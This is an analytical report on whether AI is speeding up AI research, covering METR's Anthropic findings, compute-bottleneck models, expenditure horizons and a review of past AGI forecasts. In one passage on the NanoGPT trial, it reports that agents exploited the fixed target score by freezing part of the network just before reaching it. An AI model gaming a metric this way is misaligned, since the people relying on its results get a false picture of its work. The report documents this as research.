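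Records of output avoid the problem of self-assessment but have other problems. The average Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the figure implies for research as a whole. In every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

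### AI or money

Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not be its main cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to spending and other inputs. This matters for forecasts because an acceleration that depends on ever larger budgets will fade when budget growth slows.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the case with a simple model. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computation that goes into training the models themselves, did not cause the acceleration. But that leaves R&D compute, which researchers use to test their ideas. In a model that Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the pace of software progress is proportional to

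labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles a company's effective labour, the company can produce twice as many ideas and has good reason to double the computing power for testing them. The pace of research then doubles too, but AI's labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% reduces AI's share of the acceleration to 44%.

The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives. If extra chips become more expensive as the company buys more, it will buy fewer, and AI's share will be higher. But by Tadepalli's calculation, the share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional computing rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Part of the spending is also an effect of AI, because the company would have had less reason to buy the chips if AI had not made its researchers more productive.

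The acceleration may instead come from a single technical advance. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models explain the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 well, but they explain the change since October 2025 less well, because they had already appeared during the period that METR uses for comparison.

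### What could stop the acceleration

In Greenblatt's model, with R&D compute held constant, four times as much labour raises the pace of research by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Twelve times as much labour raises it by a factor of 3.9, about double the acceleration on Anthropic's index. So either the employees' figure of 12 is too high or something else is slowing the research.

In this model, there is no limit to what extra labour can achieve. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the less favourable case in which labour and compute are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. A weighted harmonic mean with the same weights illustrates the difference:

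pace = 1 / (0.55 / L + 0.45 / C)

Here L and C are labour and R&D compute as multiples of their starting levels. In this version, quadrupling labour multiplies the pace by only 1.7, and no amount of labour can multiply it by more than 2.2 (1 ÷ 0.45) while compute stays the same. If this version is closer to the truth, doubling the pace through labour alone would come close to the limit, and further acceleration would need many more chips. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back within a year. But METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

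A shortage of good ideas may limit AI research more than a shortage of chips. A prolific contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest, told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If AI writes the code and runs the tests but people still have to decide what is worth testing, then by Amdahl's law the time people take to decide limits how much the whole process can speed up. Anthropic employees quoted by Tadepalli say they are now short of ideas and compute, but no longer of code. However, being able to run many experiments can partly make up for weak judgement, because a team that can try ten ideas at once has less need to pick the best one first.

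Research may also get harder as it advances. Economists often write this as

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

where A is the efficiency of the technology, R is the amount of research, and β is how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0, each 1% gain always takes the same effort. If β is 1, it takes twice the effort once efficiency has doubled. Now suppose that AI does the research and that R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes A^(1−β), which keeps rising if β is below 1 and falls if it is above 1. If compute for experiments stays fixed and labour has the exponent 0.55, β has to be below 0.55 for growth to keep accelerating. Two METR researchers and seven other economists work through a series of simple models of this kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that METR (2026) introduces as a way of forecasting whether capabilities will accelerate.

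The NanoGPT speedrun provides one estimate of β. As contributors cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1% cut took about the same human effort, which puts β near 0. That value favours continued acceleration, but METR doubts it would hold over a wider range. The contest also involves a tiny model, and the estimates of effort come from two interviews and an AI judge.

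### The expenditure horizon as a second measure

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget above which people are better value than an agent. It measures AI's research ability more directly than a company's pace does. The horizons in the NanoGPT trial were at most $3,300, while METR (2026) values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the ideas from the two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The maintainer judged about 70% of them good enough to accept, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" that would not help much with other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. Some of the rejected changes exploited the fixed target score, for example by freezing part of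 the network just before the model reached it. The best idea was a faster way of loading the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where each step lost time.

Anthropic's internal test of a similar skill produced a very different result. Each new model is given some training code to make faster, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up. The difference is probably due to the starting code. People had already made NanoGPT training more than 20 times as fast before METR's agents began, so the easy improvements were gone. Research at a leading AI company probably includes both neglected code and work that experts have already refined, and a model can save much time on the first without improving the second.

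Running an agent again doesn't make up for its low horizon. If an agent beats people on a budget of $1,000, a second run doesn't double the gain. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks them quickly, and a second agent of the same kind has no apples left within reach.

The exact horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work, which METR sets at $2,500 for each 1% gain. If the true cost were $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it were $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The agents also spent 70% to 90% of their budgets on experiments, many of which were probably wasteful, but METR thinks a better harness would not change the horizons dramatically.

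These modest results are consistent with the doubling at Anthropic. The NanoGPT trial measured agents working alone, while Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and supply the judgement themselves. The company was also using newer models by October. The two measures suggest that AI can speed up research considerably while people still make the important choices.

If agents ever outperform people at every budget, they will no longer have an expenditure horizon. METR says that if this holds across all the important parts of AI research, the research will be automated by many definitions. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). Redwood Research put the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at just under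 30%, about twice its previous estimate.

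## What forecasters predict and how earlier predictions fared

Most published forecasts are about AGI, or something close to it, rather than the automation of AI research. The predicted dates range from the end of 2026 to 2098, in large part because forecasters are predicting different milestones.

### The latest forecasts

Metaculus combines its users' predictions, and about 1,800 people or more have answered each of its two AGI questions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view, which draws on several models and the members' judgement. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the group's latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026.

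The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events). The individual statements in the table come from R&D World and from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), a second-hand round-up that often omits the speaker's definition of AGI.

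| Forecaster | Event | Median or stated date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI, including some robotics | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method |
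| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 | |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90% of professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every office occupation | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 | |
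| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), February 2026 | Human level on most professional tasks | By February to August 2027 | |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2026 | AGI | A few years, possibly 2027 | |
| Greg Brockman (OpenAI), spring 2026 | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | By about 2028 | |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), early 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 | |
| Andrej Karpathy (formerly OpenAI), early 2026 | AGI | About ten years away | |

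The Metaculus and LEAP ranges cover the middle half of the probability. Brockman has since said he believes OpenAI has reached AGI. Gary Marcus, who thinks language models are the wrong route to AGI, has said that AGI might not be the right goal for now.

The LEAP dates make AGI seem closer than the experts' overall forecast does, because they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. The overall probability of AGI is therefore 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in about 2057.

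Metaculus's median forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has moved both later and earlier. An older copy of the question has a median of 11 December 2026. By early 2026 the median was June 2028, and it has since moved almost ten months earlier.

### How much depends on the event

Metaculus (2023) defines weakly general AI as a "single unified software system" that meets criteria "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human". One criterion is passing a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", an award in a chatbot contest.

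To count as general AI, a system must pass a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test" in which the judge can also send images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market. The other conditions, according to Longterm Wiki, are that the system can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, average at least 90% on MMLU (a test of academic knowledge), and solve at least 90% of the problems in a programming benchmark on the first attempt.

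The harder question's median is a little over three years later. Current models have little trouble with exam questions and short programs, so much of the delay presumably comes from the robotics. A system that could do every office job would fail this test if it couldn't handle small plastic parts. None of these criteria requires lasting memory or work on a long project, so a system could also pass without being able to hold a job for a month.

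The researcher survey shows a much bigger difference, with median forecasts for two milestones 56 years apart. AI Impacts defines the first, "high-level machine intelligence", as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labor", means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. The difference was 69 years in the 2023 round, according to a review of the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

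If AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Automating every occupation therefore can't take longer, yet the researchers put it half a century later. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear, though the wording may play a part. The word "occupation" may make people think of whole jobs, with their colleagues, customers and regulations, while "task" makes them think of something like a benchmark question. Because the two forecasts are inconsistent, neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much weight.

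Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative. Researchers' median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The median expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The 2024 figure comes from 1,580 people who had published in leading venues, about a tenth of those invited. AI Impacts thinks this sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

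A less demanding definition gives much earlier dates. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median answer falls between 2029 and 2031. The poll was small, and its answers are somewhat hard to reconcile, because 52.4% also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

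Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That is at least as demanding as LEAP's definition, apart from LEAP's limit on cost, yet LEAP's experts gave only a 20% chance that AI would meet their definition by 2039. The two groups therefore also disagree about how soon AI will reach such capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to speed up everything else, assuming nobody deliberately slows it down. It also had METR's October evidence from Anthropic, which came out half a year after LEAP's survey.

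Some forecasts don't define the event they predict. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this prediction, since the report gives no definition. Benaich graded two of the previous ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

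### Cotra's forecast

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

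The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, so Cotra relied partly on results on individual tasks. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks estimated at over eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

The two forecasts differ almost entirely because they use different doubling times. The best horizon in November 2025 was about five hours. Thirteen months later, it would be about 20 hours if it doubled every 196 days, METR's figure for the period since 2019. It would be about 40 hours with the 131-day figure for the period since 2023, and more than 110 hours with the 89-day figure for the period since 2024. In January, Cotra started from the slow trend and added a little in case the faster one continued.

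Cotra's January forecast was probably too low, but it may prove closer than the correction. METR's original task suite can't measure horizons much beyond 16 hours. Benjamin Todd indirectly estimates a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best models of late 2026. That is above Cotra's January median but within the January range, and far below 100 hours.

LEAP surveyed its panellists more recently, in April and May. The median expert predicted that the best 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The experts expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. If the horizon has kept doubling every 131 days since May, it passed eight hours in November.

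### Mathematics, ARC-AGI and the sceptics

The largest known forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

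Other forecasts were also wrong, though by less. LEAP's experts were divided in 2025, and a quarter of them put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at only 30%. Todd, who expects AGI earlier than most people, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, which was a reasonable guess but a mistaken one. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

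In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation made a similar mistake about AI reasoning in unfamiliar domains. GPT-6 Astra mastered the foundation's games five months later. Forecasts about the older ARC-AGI-2 benchmark are less revealing because there was little left to predict. In October, Metaculus users expected the best score before 2027 to be 96.5%, but GPT-5.6 had already passed 90% in July.

Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people, according to R&D World, and it did meet with considerable criticism when it came out. He took this as a sign that scaling, or improving models with more data and computation, had begun to fail. Progress over the following year is evidence against the broader conclusion that AI was stalling, but it is weaker evidence about scaling alone, because much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and better harnesses.

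Forecasters have also overestimated benchmark progress, including on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The predictions Epoch AI checked came from a survey that anyone could take, so a company's marketing alone doesn't explain the error.

### AI 2027 compared with events

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superhuman AI. It makes unusually many specific predictions, so it is easier to check. Its dates differed slightly from its authors' forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Todd describes it as the single path the authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median.

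The table gives the main results so far, mostly from the authors' own grading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | About right |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Too low: Anthropic was at about $65 billion |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About right: roughly four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
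| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and gives priority to acquiring chips | Apparently not |
| The leading company can keep out cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders | No, if it also has to be safe from current AI agents |
| The public comes to see AI as a major issue | The authors' biggest error: their chosen survey showed no change |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Behind schedule in August, about five months ahead in November |

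The technical and commercial predictions did better than those about governments, security and public opinion. In February 2026 the authors put progress at about two thirds of the scenario's speed and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By August they had raised their estimate of the pace to 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

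Their predicted dates then moved earlier again. In its spring update, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, all the members who made forecasts thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

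The main reason for the last change was METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In even the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

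When a model assigns such a low probability to something that then seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is probably wrong. The authors suspect the model is wrong, and they published within days because they considered the matter urgent. But the measurement is uncertain too. For example, if Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for only 44% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI falls to a factor of about 1.4 (2^0.44).

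Kokotajlo had an earlier success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast of the next five years. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that by 2025 the forecast read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the period. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he isn't an independent judge, but anyone can compare the public 2021 text with what happened.

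### Predictions about work

Predictions that AI would replace workers by a certain date have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions, five of which had come due by September. Only one of those five came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The four failures include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. Agents did arrive that year, but the first ones for consumers did badly. Observer reports that agentic web browsers struggled to find users and that a trial of shopping through ChatGPT at Walmart was disappointing.

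The last failure, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025, was nearly right for his own company, Anthropic. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic still needed its engineers, though, because writing code was only part of their job. That same month, Amodei also said the industry was six to 12 months away from AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish. With only weeks left, that prediction looks doubtful, since OpenAI's figures show that in October its agents succeeded at only 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks.

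Todd finds that company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. This pattern comes from short-term predictions, and there is no good reason to apply it to AGI, which could be delayed because it requires an ability that nobody knows how to build.

### What the record can show

There is good evidence that people underestimate AI progress on benchmarks, but less that they overestimate its effects on work. Todd predicted that the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026. The best model scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and AI reached 53% in 2025. Most of the other forecasters had predicted even lower scores.

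These errors share a cause, however, so dozens of missed forecasts may contain little more information than one. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and many people, including Todd, assumed something between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so nearly all their benchmark forecasts were too low. If it had faded, nearly all of them might have been too high.

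The scorecard's timing also biases it toward finding that forecasts were too low. Todd graded forecasts for the end of 2026 in October. A forecast that is too low fails as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. Todd's own prediction that the leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by then looks too high, but it didn't yet count as a miss. The Ledger has the opposite bias because it collects the predictions that got the most attention, often by being extreme.

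People still disagree widely about how much work AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Yet 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, so the public doesn't dismiss AI in general. Workers may know about parts of their jobs that AI companies overlook, or they may find it hard to imagine a machine doing what they do.

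The fairest comparison uses forecasters who made both kinds of prediction, and they underestimated both how well AI would do on tests and how much people would use it at work. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. They correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The overestimates came mainly from prominent individuals who predicted that AI would soon do the work by itself.
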